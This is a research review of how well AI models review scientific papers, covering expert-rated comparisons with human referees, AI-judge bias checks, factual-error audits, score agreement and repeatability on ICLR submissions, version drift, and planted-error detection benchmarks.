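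A single AI review covered 27% of a referee's criticisms, about the same as a second referee would. The three models together would not fully replace the referees, because although they commented on the parts of the paper behind 83% of the human criticisms, they made the same point in only 46% of cases. Of the pairs of criticisms from two different models, 21% were similar, compared with 3% for two humans. The limit of five criticisms may explain some of this overlap, since reviewers who name only their main concerns are more likely to raise the same ones. Even so, a second or third AI review evidently adds less than a second or third human review.

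### Recurring weaknesses

Of the scientists' optional comments, 260 described a weakness of the AI reviews. The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the model lacked knowledge of the field's normal practices. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not documenting its analysis well enough for outsiders to reproduce it. The expert agreed that the details were missing but explained that the collaboration keeps them inside CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and that nobody expects authors to publish them. Another 46 comments concerned demands that were too harsh or outside the paper's scope.

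Some of these complaints are debatable. An expert who shares a field's habits may dismiss a reasonable challenge to them, and a physicist at another institution might well want the missing details. But authors usually can't change how a whole collaboration releases its data, so the criticism would do little to improve that paper.

In 37 comments, experts pointed out that a model had called something missing when it was in the paper. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, criticised an air-quality study for not correcting climate models' known tendency to underestimate fine-particle pollution in China. The manuscript included an equation that made this correction by adjusting the climate models' output to measurements from 2012 to 2017. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute such errors to the amount of material. When an agent has read more than it can hold at once, it summarises what it has read so far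 and loses details. Other comments described the three AI reviews as repetitive, or individual reviews as long and vague, with no clear request to the authors.

The 132 favourable comments mostly praised the models for work that people tend to skip, such as checking statistical assumptions, comparing sections and reading the submitted code. In a paper on neural networks for quantum physics, GPT-5.2 found that the central formula in the text did not match the published algorithm, so a reader couldn't tell which version the authors had run. No other reviewer had checked this, and the expert wrote that doing so regularly would take too much time.

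### Claude against well-paid reviewers

King and Worthington used a different human standard, reviews from rapidPeer. Their institute at Harvard runs this service, which pays outside experts to review faculty members' drafts before journal submission. Reviewers must read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice, and those who do good work are likely to get another paid review. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of their review as high or very high. The study covered all 124 eligible papers from 2019 to 2026 and their 134 human reviews. In an interview with Jones for *AI Article Review "Better Than Humans at Their Best"* (2026), King said that both researchers had expected to find a good justification for human reviewing, and so for rapidPeer.

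Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper under two conditions. In the matched condition, it had the manuscript and the human reviewers' guidelines, but no tools. In the tuned condition, it had a custom prompt and web search, which it used about 12 times per review. King and Worthington wrote the prompt before any judging and left out the judging criteria. According to a Chinese news report on the study, Sina's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), the prompt told Claude to look for earlier research the manuscript had missed, cite only sources it had found, and begin with the two or three most important problems.

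OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the main judge. It picked the better of each human review and the AI review of the same paper, then compared the two in up to seven areas, such as methods and sources, and rated them from 0 to 10. It made every comparison twice, reversing the order of the reviews the second time, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 picked it both times.

The tuned AI review won all 132 comparisons that had a winner. In the other two, GPT-5.5 changed its choice when the order of the reviews changed. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) notes that one of the paper's figures appears, without explanation, to show 134 wins out of 134, but the difference hardly matters. Sina reports average ratings of 8.7 for Claude and 6.0 for the human reviewers.

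The largest gaps were in areas where tools or thoroughness help most. For sources, the tuned reviews averaged 9.55 and the human ones 4.73, but without web search Claude won only 62% of the comparisons. For figures and tables, the human average was 2.95, partly because many reviewers did not mention them. This omission matters if a figure is misleading, but a reviewer with no complaint about the figures may reasonably leave them out.

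### Whether the AI judge was partial

A model may prefer text written by other models, so a nearly perfect record with an AI judge may reflect bias. For this reason, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company and ran several further checks, which Sina describes in detail. Claude won all 44 comparisons between reviews of similar length. When Claude rewrote all the human reviews in its own style without changing their points, they still won no comparisons, and their average rating fell slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. When Claude and GPT swapped roles as reviewer and judge over 416 comparisons, AI reviews won more than 90% whichever model judged.

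GPT-5.5 made its overall choice without seeing the paper, so it could have favoured a fluent but mistaken review. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that when GPT-5.5 later had the full manuscript, it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of 134 pairs. Claude did not seem to benefit from having seen the published papers in training. Without web access, its reviews averaged 8.2 for papers from 2022 or earlier and 8.1 for those from 2025 and 2026.

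These checks make it unlikely that style, length or order explains the result, but they don't exclude a preference about substance that the models share. If both Claude and GPT score broad coverage above one deep objection, neither rewriting the reviews nor swapping the judges would reveal it. A later benchmark of 78 papers by Kim, Yoon and colleagues, in which a model applies the three-step rating, gives some reason for concern. The model gave full marks to 89% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 60% from the scientists in the main study. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the two figures were close, at 53% and 50%. So an AI judge can rate one AI reviewer much higher than experts do without doing the same for another, though this comparison does not show how it would rate human reviews.

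*AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026) reports that three former editors of leading journals each compared the same ten pairs of reviews, without knowing that one review in each pair came from a model. They chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). This is good evidence that experienced editors find the AI reviews more impressive, but it covers only ten papers, which the editors had not read. Sina emphasises that the editors agreed with GPT-5.5 more often (87%) than with one another (80%). The higher figure is just arithmetic, because a judge that always picks the AI review will agree with the editors exactly as often as they pick it.

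Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further objections from other researchers. The papers were almost all quantitative, a model had generated the areas for comparison, and the editors were probably not specialists in the papers' subjects. The editors' lack of expertise seems the most serious problem, since a non-specialist can judge whether a review is clear and thorough but may not notice that its advice is wrong for the field. The objection to the model-generated areas is weaker, because the overall ranking did not depend on them. Erz himself considers models excellent at reviewing papers and uses them on his own drafts.

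### The comparison of factual errors

King and Worthington also tested whether the reviews described the papers accurately. They split the matched AI reviews and the human reviews into individual claims, and a model checked each claim against the manuscript with its source hidden. The model marked a claim wrong only if the manuscript contained evidence against it. For example, a complaint that a paper had no robustness checks would be wrong if there were some in section 5. Claims that the model could not verify counted towards the total but not as errors.

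EconoTimes reports that, by this measure, 152 of 956 assessments of human claims found an error (15.9%), compared with 57 of 1,039 for Claude (5.5%). At least one error appeared in 64% of the human reviews and 37% of the AI reviews. The human rate is surprisingly high, given that the reviewers were paid experts whom rapidPeer had told to read the whole paper.

The checker seems reliable at this narrow task. Sina reports that a person rechecked 90 of its verdicts and agreed with 87, and that in the other three it had wrongly faulted Claude. The researchers also planted 258 false statements, made by changing a few words in true ones. The checker caught all of them and rejected none of 258 true statements. Natural mistakes are often subtler than these, but a few misjudged claims could not explain the threefold difference.

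The tuned reviews cited 651 works with standard identifiers, and the researchers found all of them in databases. In a sample of 100 citations whose use they could judge, 99 were relevant. This is a substantial improvement on earlier models, which often invented references. The tuned reviews also received the highest ratings, but the audit that measured the error rate of claims about the manuscript did not include them.

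King and Worthington did not test whether either kind of review led to a better paper, or what would happen if a whole field relied on AI reviews. rapidPeer's reviewers also advise authors rather than recommend acceptance or rejection. Turner accepts the result for advice to authors but thinks an accountable person should still decide whether a sound paper is important enough to publish.

### Smaller comparisons at journals

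Before these studies, researchers mostly asked whether a model's comments could help authors at all. Liang, Zhang and colleagues examined this in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?*, posted in October 2023, several generations of models ago. King and Worthington list a 2024 paper by Liang and colleagues among those that recommended AI only as a supplement.

Journals have since made their own comparisons, with mixed results. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues gave five models (GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 2.0 Flash) the same single prompt to review papers submitted to *The BMJ*. An experienced editor rated the AI reviews and two human reviews of each paper on a standard form with eight questions, each scored from 1 to 5. The AI reviews averaged 4.12 for identifying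 strengths and weaknesses, against 2.70 for the human reviews, and 4.00 against 3.00 for constructiveness.

These preliminary figures come from one editor and only five papers. The 35 reviews are therefore not independent, and one paper with two poor human reviews could shift the averages considerably. The researchers plan to cover 200 submissions to four journals, with a second editor and a survey of authors, which would be a much better test.

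King and Worthington note that one comparison from 2026 favoured human reviewers and another favoured AI. Rajakumar and colleagues found that human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT on 119 articles in *BMJ Open*. Zancanaro and colleagues had two editors rate reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from AI. The editors rated Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human reviewers on five of seven criteria. Both results could hold if the AI reviews were well organised and constructive but covered a narrower range of points. The models and prompts may also have differed, so neither result is necessarily typical of AI reviews.

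### Why the two main studies disagree about false criticisms

In the study of *Nature*-family papers, every model made more false criticisms than the top-rated human. In the Harvard study, Claude's share of false claims was about a third of the human reviewers' share. These findings can both be right because the studies differ in several ways that affect the results.

The choice of human reviewers explains part of the disagreement. King and Worthington counted errors by all their reviewers, while the other study compared GPT-5.2 with the best reviewer of each paper, picked with hindsight. GPT-5.2's 86.2% correct is almost exactly halfway between the top-rated and lowest-rated humans (92.3% and 79.1%), so it might have done about as well as an ordinary referee. The choice of reviewers does not explain a threefold advantage for Claude.

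The definition of an error probably matters more. Under the three-step rating, a criticism was incorrect if the expert thought the problem did not exist. Kim, Yoon and colleagues attribute most of the incorrect AI criticisms to ignorance of the subfield's methods, losing track of long material, and inflating minor issues. The Harvard audit could detect the second, because a model that overlooks a passage will contradict the manuscript, but it would usually miss the other two. For example, "The authors should release their fitted parameters" contradicts nothing in the particle physics paper, so it would pass the audit even though the expert considered it irrelevant. The audit therefore leaves out the kind of mistake that experts most often complained about in AI reviews.

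The judges also differed. A model given the manuscript is good at finding sentences that contradict a claim, and it doesn't get tired. Scientists in the subfield know things that aren't in the manuscript, but they often disagree with each other. The Harvard figures are therefore more precise, but they measure something narrower.

Claude Opus 4.8 was also newer than the three models the scientists rated, and it may have been more accurate. The benchmark gives little support for steady improvement between versions, since Opus 4.7 received full marks for 71% of its criticisms and Opus 4.5 for 75%. However, full marks depended on significance and evidence as well as accuracy, and the benchmark did not include Opus 4.8. The amount of material may also have mattered. Claude had one manuscript to read at Harvard, while the agents in the other study often had supplementary files and code too. Half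 of the papers in that study came with 18 or more code files.

Researchers could fairly easily find out how much of the disagreement comes from the definition. The manuscripts and referees' reports for the 82 *Nature*-family papers are public, so the Harvard audit could be run on them and on the AI reviews of the same papers. If the models made fewer errors than the referees, the definition would be the main cause. If the models still made more, the newer model or the simpler reading task would be a likelier explanation.

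## How well AI scores agree with human judgements and with themselves

Having experts rate reviews is slow and expensive. A cheaper and much more common method is to have a model score papers that already have human scores, then compare the two sets of scores. ICLR publishes its reviews, so most of this research uses ICLR papers. The method can cover thousands of papers, but it measures the model against the kind of human judgement that varied so much in the NeurIPS experiments.

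### Level and order

A model's scores can match human scores in level, in order, or in both. Suppose human reviewers give three papers 3, 5 and 6. A model that gives them 6, 8 and 9 ranks them in the same order but scores each one 3 points higher. A model that gives them 6, 5 and 3 matches the human average but reverses the order.

Researchers can measure score inflation as the average difference between the model's ratings and the human ones. For order, many studies use Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rank the papers identically, 0 when the rankings are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, the formula is

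*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))*

where n is the number of papers and d is the difference between a paper's two ranks.

Qin, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review*, studied both kinds of agreement on 7,083 ICLR 2024 submissions. They compared four models and tried ten prompts with one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports that adding guidance for area chairs to the prompt reduced the average gap between AI and human scores from 1.46 points to 0.20. The added guidance barely improved agreement on how the papers ranked, with the rank correlation rising from 0.377 to 0.387.

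### Generous and harsh models

Early studies mostly found that AI reviewers gave higher scores than human reviewers. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025) used NeurIPS 2022 papers, whose human reviews predate ChatGPT. It paired each AI review with a human review that made the same overall recommendation. The models still gave higher marks for soundness, presentation and contribution, and Claude's marks were the most inflated.

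Some more recent models score papers higher than human reviewers do, while others score them lower. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had twelve models rate 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025 on ten-point scales. Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points higher than the human reviewers did, depending on the conference. GPT-5.4 scored the two sets of ICLR papers about half a point lower than the human reviewers did. Most models, including some that rated conservatively, also reported more confidence in their ratings than the human reviewers did.

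Li and colleagues found that models overrate weaker papers in particular. Any independent reviewer would do this to some extent, because a paper with very low human scores has often had unusually harsh reviewers, and a fresh opinion will tend to be higher. But luck with reviewers averages out over a whole sample, so it cannot explain why Llama's scores were too high overall.

Different models can give the same papers very different scores. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) had six AI reviewers rate the same 150 papers. The most generous averaged 8.43, close to a clear "accept", and rated 99% of the papers a weak accept or better. Claude Haiku averaged 3.95 and rated only 7% that highly. At least one of these two must have scored the papers far too high or far too low overall, whatever scores human reviewers would have given.

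Models disagree just as much about journal articles. Hamroun (2026), in *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, had four models review 200 articles published that year in 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Three quarters of the 800 reviews recommended major revision or rejection, but individual models' rates ranged from 17.5% to 100%. Hamroun treats these verdicts as errors because the articles had already passed editorial review. That doesn't quite follow, since human reviewers might also want major changes to a published article, and journals do publish flawed work. But however good the articles were, a model that recommends major revision or rejection 100% of the time doesn't help an editor choose between papers.

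*Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that the review template strongly affected how well a model's scores matched human ones. One system it tested, AgentReview, gave nearly every paper a score between 4 and 6. This narrow range is unsurprising, because its instructions forbade scores of 7 or higher before the authors had replied, except for exceptionally original papers.

### Telling good papers from weak ones

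Ranking papers is the harder test, and results depend on the model and how much of the paper it is given. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) had GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, rate 11,513 papers from their abstracts alone. Its ratings, averaged over three runs, correlated with the human standard at only 0.204.

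Other studies test whether a model can predict acceptance. They often report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5. In *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026), GPT-5.5 reached 0.693 on ICLR papers, and a model the researchers trained for the task reached 0.759.

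AI scores agree less well with human judgements on fine distinctions among good papers. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, 2026) compared models from three companies with human reviewers on 300 ICLR 2026 submissions. The models' ratings broadly followed the decision to accept or reject. But human reviewers rated the papers that became talks above those that became posters, and none of the models did.

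Guo's study gives the most recent results. Between November 8 and 15, 2026, he had twenty models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic review ICLR 2027 submissions using the conference's review form, without web access. The human reviews were already public, but the conference had not yet made its decisions, so no model could have learned those decisions in training. Reviewers use the form to rate a paper from 1 (clear rejection) to 4 (clear acceptance). Guo also asked each model to estimate the paper's percentile among all submissions, from 0 (weakest) to 100 (strongest).

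To compare a model with a person, Guo picked one of each paper's three human reviewers at random and used the average of the other two as the standard. On 99 papers, Claude Opus 5.5's percentiles correlated with that average at 0.44, against 0.23 for the single human reviewer. On 119 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra reached 0.31 and 0.32, against 0.14 for the human. These samples are small, and the 95% intervals for all three differences just include zero. Percentiles allow finer distinctions than a four-point rating, but when Guo reduced them to four levels, the models' leads stayed about the same and Opus 5.5's interval no longer included zero. At the least, the best current models appear to rank papers about as well as one more human reviewer would. Guo has registered a further test on 1,000 submissions, which he will score after ICLR announces its decisions on December 16, 2026.

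The models' ratings were much less informative. On the 24 papers that all twenty models reviewed, they gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 usable reviews, whereas human reviewers gave a 1 or a 4 about a sixth of the time. GPT-6.1 Sol gave a 1 or a 2 to 16 of 20 papers that had won awards at leading conferences. Its median percentile was 56.5 for both award papers and ordinary submissions. Gemini 4 Argon did better, with medians of 77 for award papers and 58 for ordinary submissions. On a small set of ICLR 2026 papers, GPT-6.1 Sol's ratings separated accepted from rejected papers no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.49), while its percentiles reached 0.66.

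Studies of papers with public decisions have another weakness, because the models may remember the papers. Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 only the titles of 60 ICLR 2026 submissions. It named a first author for 27 of them and was right every time. Claude Opus 4.6 stated in 11 of its reviews that it recognised the paper, and it accepted all 11, although about five acceptances would be expected from its record on similar papers. It can't simply have remembered the decisions, since ICLR had rejected three of those papers and a fourth had been withdrawn. Memory does not always distort the result. Guo cites a finding by Konan and colleagues that GPT-5.5 predicted acceptance equally well for papers it recognised and papers it did not.

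Grant proposals may be harder for a model to judge than finished papers. The closest comparison here is with research ideas. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), language-processing researchers scored ideas written by people and by AI, and models then tried to tell the top quarter from the bottom quarter. The AI Scientist project's automated reviewer agreed with the researchers 43.3% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Models have changed a great deal since 2024, so this is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that funders should not assume results on finished papers carry over to proposals.

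### What agreement with noisy scores can prove

Human scores are so noisy that no reviewer's correlation with them could get close to 1, so a correlation of 0.44 is better than it sounds. Across 36,464 ICLR 2027 submissions with three public reviews, Guo found a correlation of 0.20 between one reviewer's rating and the average of the other two.

A rough calculation assumes that each human score is the paper's quality, which all reviewers see, plus noise independent for each reviewer. A correlation of 0.20 would then mean that quality accounts for about 15% of the variation in single scores. A model that judged quality perfectly would correlate with the average of two reviewers at about 0.5, so on these assumptions 0.44 is close to the highest correlation possible.

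"Quality" in this calculation means whatever the reviewers have in common, which could include a liking for fashionable topics or polished prose as well as an ability to recognise sound work. A model that learned these shared tastes could agree with reviewers more closely than they agree with each other without being any better at spotting a false theorem. *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* describes this danger as "trading variance for bias", meaning that the AI reviewer is more consistent than people but relies on misleading cues.

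High agreement therefore shows that a model can predict how reviewers will react, which is useful for some purposes, such as deciding which papers need an extra reviewer. It does not show that the paper's claims are true. Low agreement is hard to interpret unless a human reviewer is measured against the same standard on the same papers, as in Guo's comparison. If the human does clearly better there, noise in the standard does not explain the gap, because it affects both of them. Even a high correlation does not show where a conference should set its cut-off for acceptance, because correlation does not measure whether the model's scores are too high or too low overall.

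### Asking the same model twice

Yang, Li and colleagues at the University of Auckland tested the repeatability of AI reviews in *Can We Believe AI Peer Review?* (October 2026). According to Voss's *56.5% Score Drift* (2026), they had each model review 200 papers from ICLR 2025 and 2026 ten times under identical conditions, for nearly 14,000 reviews in all. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave identical scores across the ten runs for 56.5% of papers. For GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the figure was in the low thirties.

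This is a strict measure, because a single different score in ten runs counts as a failure. If every paper had the same chance of getting its usual score on each run, a chance of about 94% would produce the 56.5%, and about 89% would produce a figure in the low thirties. So two GPT-6 Sol reviews of the same paper would usually give the same score. Voss considers it a basic failure for a reviewer to change a paper's score from 6 to 7 within a week. Most human reviewers would probably fail by that standard too, although they are rarely asked to review the same paper twice.

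The scores stayed within one point for 91.5% to 100% of papers, depending on the model. The importance of a one-point difference depends on the scale. Li and colleagues note that ICLR's 2025 form allowed only scores of 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10. The only one-point step on that scale is from 5 to 6, which moves a paper from just below the acceptance threshold to just above it.

Small changes in score also matter more when a model gives most papers similar scores. In Huang and Zhou's study, GPT-4o mini's score for a paper typically varied by only about 0.23 points between runs, but this was enough to reorder the papers, and the rankings from two runs correlated at just 0.363. Averaging scores across runs reduces this noise, but even with five runs the model was hardly any better at identifying papers that deserved rejection, because it still gave nearly all of them passing scores.

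Other models are more consistent. Konan and colleagues repeated their acceptance predictions on about 200 papers and found GPT-5.4 almost perfectly repeatable, while Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same decision 89.4% of the time. *Into the Unknown* (2026) had models grade 52 pieces of research by AI agents four times each. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade in all four runs for 86.5% of them, and Claude Opus 5.5 for 57.7%. GPT-6 Astra's grades on the later stages were perfectly consistent, but partly because it had passed no submission through the first two.

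### Replacing one version with another

Differences between model versions can be far larger than these differences between runs. Guo measured them with the accept share, the percentage of papers that a model rates 3 or 4. On 183 randomly drawn ICLR 2027 submissions, the accept share was 62% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and 10% for Opus 5.5, released in September. Opus 4.6 accepted 95 papers that Opus 5.5 rejected, and no papers changed in the other direction. On 60 submissions, the accept share fell from 68% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 15% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

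The change was not gradual across the intermediate versions. The table gives the share of papers each model accepted out of the 24 that every model reviewed, though a couple of papers are excluded for some models.

| Reviewer | Accept share |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79% |
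| Gemini 4 Argon | 33% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 8% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 8% |
| Human reviewers | 31% |

Random variation can't explain the large drops. When Guo reran the oldest and newest Claude and Gemini models, at most five papers switched between accept and reject, compared with 15 or more between versions. Opus 4.6 was far too lenient by human standards and Opus 5.5 was too harsh, so the newest version isn't simply better calibrated. OpenAI's models were harsh throughout, accepting between 0% and 29% of papers.

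Telling a model how many papers the conference accepts may not correct its scores. Guo's prompt said that about 30% of submissions get in and that roughly the top 30% should receive a 3 or 4. Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%, while Opus 4.6 rose to 92%, which widened the gap to 79 points. This doesn't necessarily contradict Qin and colleagues, whose longer guidance did correct the level, since they used a different model and a different prompt. But a correction that works for one version may fail for the next.

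Much of the drift came from what the models wrote about the papers. Guo removed all scores and recommendations from the reviews by the two Opus versions and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate what was left, without seeing the papers. It rated more than a third of Opus 4.6's critiques as favouring acceptance, but only 1% of Opus 5.5's. Harsher wording explained only part of this difference, about two thirds of which remained after another model rewrote every critique in neutral language. The rewritten critiques listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. GPT-6.1 Sol checked the weaknesses listed for 30 of the papers and judged that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's.

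If that check is right, the newer version found roughly twice as many real problems, which is more useful to an author revising a paper. But a list of 27 weaknesses makes almost any paper look bad, and the model seems not to have adjusted its rating for this. Guo suggests using models to find possible problems and rank papers, and leaving people to decide how much each problem matters.

The two Opus versions agreed much more on the order of the papers than on how high to score them. On 57 papers, the shares they accepted differed by 44 percentage points, but their percentiles correlated at 0.73. The order also changed somewhat between two runs of the same version, with correlations of 0.87 for Opus 5.5 and 0.94 for Opus 4.6. A conference could therefore accept each version's top 30% instead of every paper above a fixed score. With that rule, the two versions gave the same verdict on about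 46 of 56 papers, compared with 32 using their raw ratings. The rule did not detectably bring either version closer to the human scores.

A venue that relies on a fixed cut-off score must keep using one version of the model or retest the cut-off after every change. That may be awkward, because Anthropic released five versions of Opus between February and September 2026, and a large conference can take four months to review its papers.

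### Panels of several models

If one model's scores are unreliable, averaging the scores of several models might help, and there is some evidence that the result would at least be consistent. *APRES* (2026) imitated the NeurIPS experiments by comparing decisions from different models, and found that they disagreed much less than human committees did. Agreement was highest between models from the same company, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, but this would also be expected if related models made the same mistakes.

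Wei, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Second Opinions or Echoes?*, tested how much a panel of AI reviewers improves on a single one. They had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. Individually, the models' scores agreed with human reviewers' scores as well as other humans' did, and Kimi K3 did best. But all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as human reviewers' errors.

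A standard formula illustrates why correlated errors matter so much, although it is not the method Wei and colleagues used. Suppose n reviewers are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of r. The random error in their average score is then as large as it would be for this number of fully independent reviewers:

*effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)*

Reviewers each count in full when the correlation between their errors, r, is 0, and count as one reviewer when r is 1, because they all make the same error. Eight reviewers with an r of 0.3 count as 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6. The table shows how quickly the benefit of a larger panel disappears.

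| Error correlation | 3 reviewers | 8 reviewers | 100 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 8.0 | 100.0 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 4.7 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however large the panel. The 2.6 in the table happens to fall within the range that Wei and colleagues found, but the two figures measure different things, because theirs counts human reviewers, who differ from the models in accuracy and whose own errors are somewhat correlated.

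*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a similar limit on simpler tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its nine models together counted as 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes, compared with an estimated 4.0 to 5.8 for people. The best single model was clearly more accurate than the panel on two of the three datasets, and on the third the two were about equally accurate.

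Models also miss the same problems as each other. When Wei and colleagues pooled all eight reviews, 33% to 47% of the weaknesses raised by human reviewers appeared in none of them. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026) points out that this measure leaves out problems that only the models found. It also counts every human criticism as worth making, though some were surely wrong or trivial. So the models didn't necessarily miss a third or more of the real problems, but they did miss much of what the human reviewers cared about.

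Other studies suggest which topics AI reviewers might neglect. Nearly all of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tested devoted a smaller share of their criticisms to clarity than human reviewers did, with a difference of 20 percentage points for GPT-5 mini. Several models focused more than the human reviewers on whether others could reproduce the work. In the comparison by Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, human reviewers were more likely to raise the computing resources a method needs, while the models more often asked for comparisons with other methods. If all the models neglect a topic, adding another model won't do much to cover it.

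Panels seem more useful for finding specific mistakes than for scoring, because only one system has to catch a mistake, while averaging improves a score only if the systems' scoring errors cancel out. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted errors in astrophysics papers and recorded which ones each of six AI reviewing systems caught. The correlations between pairs of systems ranged from 0.2 to 0.54, so a second system often found errors that the first had missed.

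Discussion did not make the models more independent. Wei and colleagues simulated the later stages of conference review, from the authors' reply to the area chair's decision. Newsroom America reports that when the models read each other's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human assessments. Human reviewers also converge. *The Review Lottery* cites a study in which disagreement between ICLR reviewers fell by 9% to 10% after the authors replied, and the other reviewers' scores were among the best predictors of a reviewer's final score. But people start with more varied errors, so discussion has more to correct. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using a more diverse set of models, pointing out missed weaknesses and discouraging conformity, but none both restored independent judgement and improved the panel's scores.

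In a separate experiment, nine models took the area chair's role and made the final decision. They unanimously contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they worked from AI reviews, compared with 5.8% when they worked from the human reviews. Part of this difference is expected, because the conference had used those same human reviews to make its decisions. Some of the conference's decisions may also have been wrong. Still, the unanimous disagreements matter because an area chair who saw nine models agree would probably treat their verdict as close to certain.

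## Tests with known errors in the paper

Expert ratings and human scores cannot show everything a reviewer missed, because nobody has a complete list of a paper's flaws. Some researchers therefore test reviewers on papers that contain a known error.

One way to create these tests is to insert an error into a paper. For example, in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) changed a 2.25-fold speed-up to 2.5-fold in one part of a paper and left the original figure in the results. Researchers can easily make hundreds of errors of whatever type they like this way, but artificial errors may be easier to find or more trivial than the mistakes scientists make. The other way is to collect papers whose authors have admitted an error. These errors are real, but they are fewer and include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

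Both designs give a detection rate, which some studies call recall:

*detection rate = known errors found / known errors in the papers*

A false alarm is a reported problem that does not exist. False alarms are harder to count than detected errors, because a report that does not match the known error may point to another real one. Many studies give only the detection rate, which a system can raise simply by reporting more problems.

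### How often people notice an inserted error

Human reviewers set a low standard for finding planted errors. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw. Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University described the experiment in a talk that Makkuni (2025) reported in *Nihar Shah on LLMs, peer review and science integrity*. His team planted a blatant error in one paper, a less apparent error in another and an extremely subtle error in a third. For the blatant error, 54 reviewers did not comment on the part of the paper containing it, 19 thought that part was sound, and one wrote that it "looks really fishy". Makkuni does not account for the other five.

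Most of these reviewers said nothing about the error, and some may never have checked that part of the paper. One paper cannot establish a general rate. The journal reviewers in the experiment that Porsdam Mann and colleagues cite did better, though they still missed most of the planted weaknesses. Both results suggest that a model could miss many errors and still find more than a typical reviewer.

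Shah's team also tested GPT-4, which repeatedly found the most obvious flaw but found the less apparent one only when the researchers directed it to the relevant section. In an earlier test, from 2023, Liu and Shah gave GPT-4 a set of 13 short computer science papers, each with a deliberate error, and it found seven of the errors. A short paper written for a test is much easier to check than a full manuscript, and GPT-4 is now several generations old.

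### The AAAI-26 benchmark

Biswas and colleagues built a much larger test for the staged system that AAAI used at its 2026 conference. They took 120 papers from the previous year's conference and had GPT-5.4 edit the source files to create 783 errors, each in its own copy of a paper. There were five types of error, one for each of the system's main stages. "Story" errors, for example, concern the problem, the gap in earlier research or the main contribution, and "evaluations" errors include missing comparisons and misread data.

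The staged system, which ran on GPT-5, reviewed every altered paper. For comparison, the researchers generated a review of each paper from a single prompt. Another model judged whether each review explicitly identified the inserted error. People checked 40 of these judgements and agreed with 39. The table shows the detection rates for the single-prompt review, the stage that specialised in each type of error, and the staged system's final review.

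| Type of error | Single prompt | Specialised stage | Final review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 35.3% | 66.7% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 41.6% | 52.0% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 51.6% | 67.3% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 61.1% | 69.4% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 26.0% | 53.2% | 44.8% |
| All | 42.9% | 61.4% | 63.9% |

The staged system did better than a single prompt on every type of error, and the differences are too large to be due to chance. It gained most on story errors, which a single prompt usually missed. The specialised stage found 82 significance errors but the final review mentioned only 69, so the system dropped at least 13 while writing the review. A conference could recover some of these by giving area chairs the reports from each stage, although they would then have much more to read.

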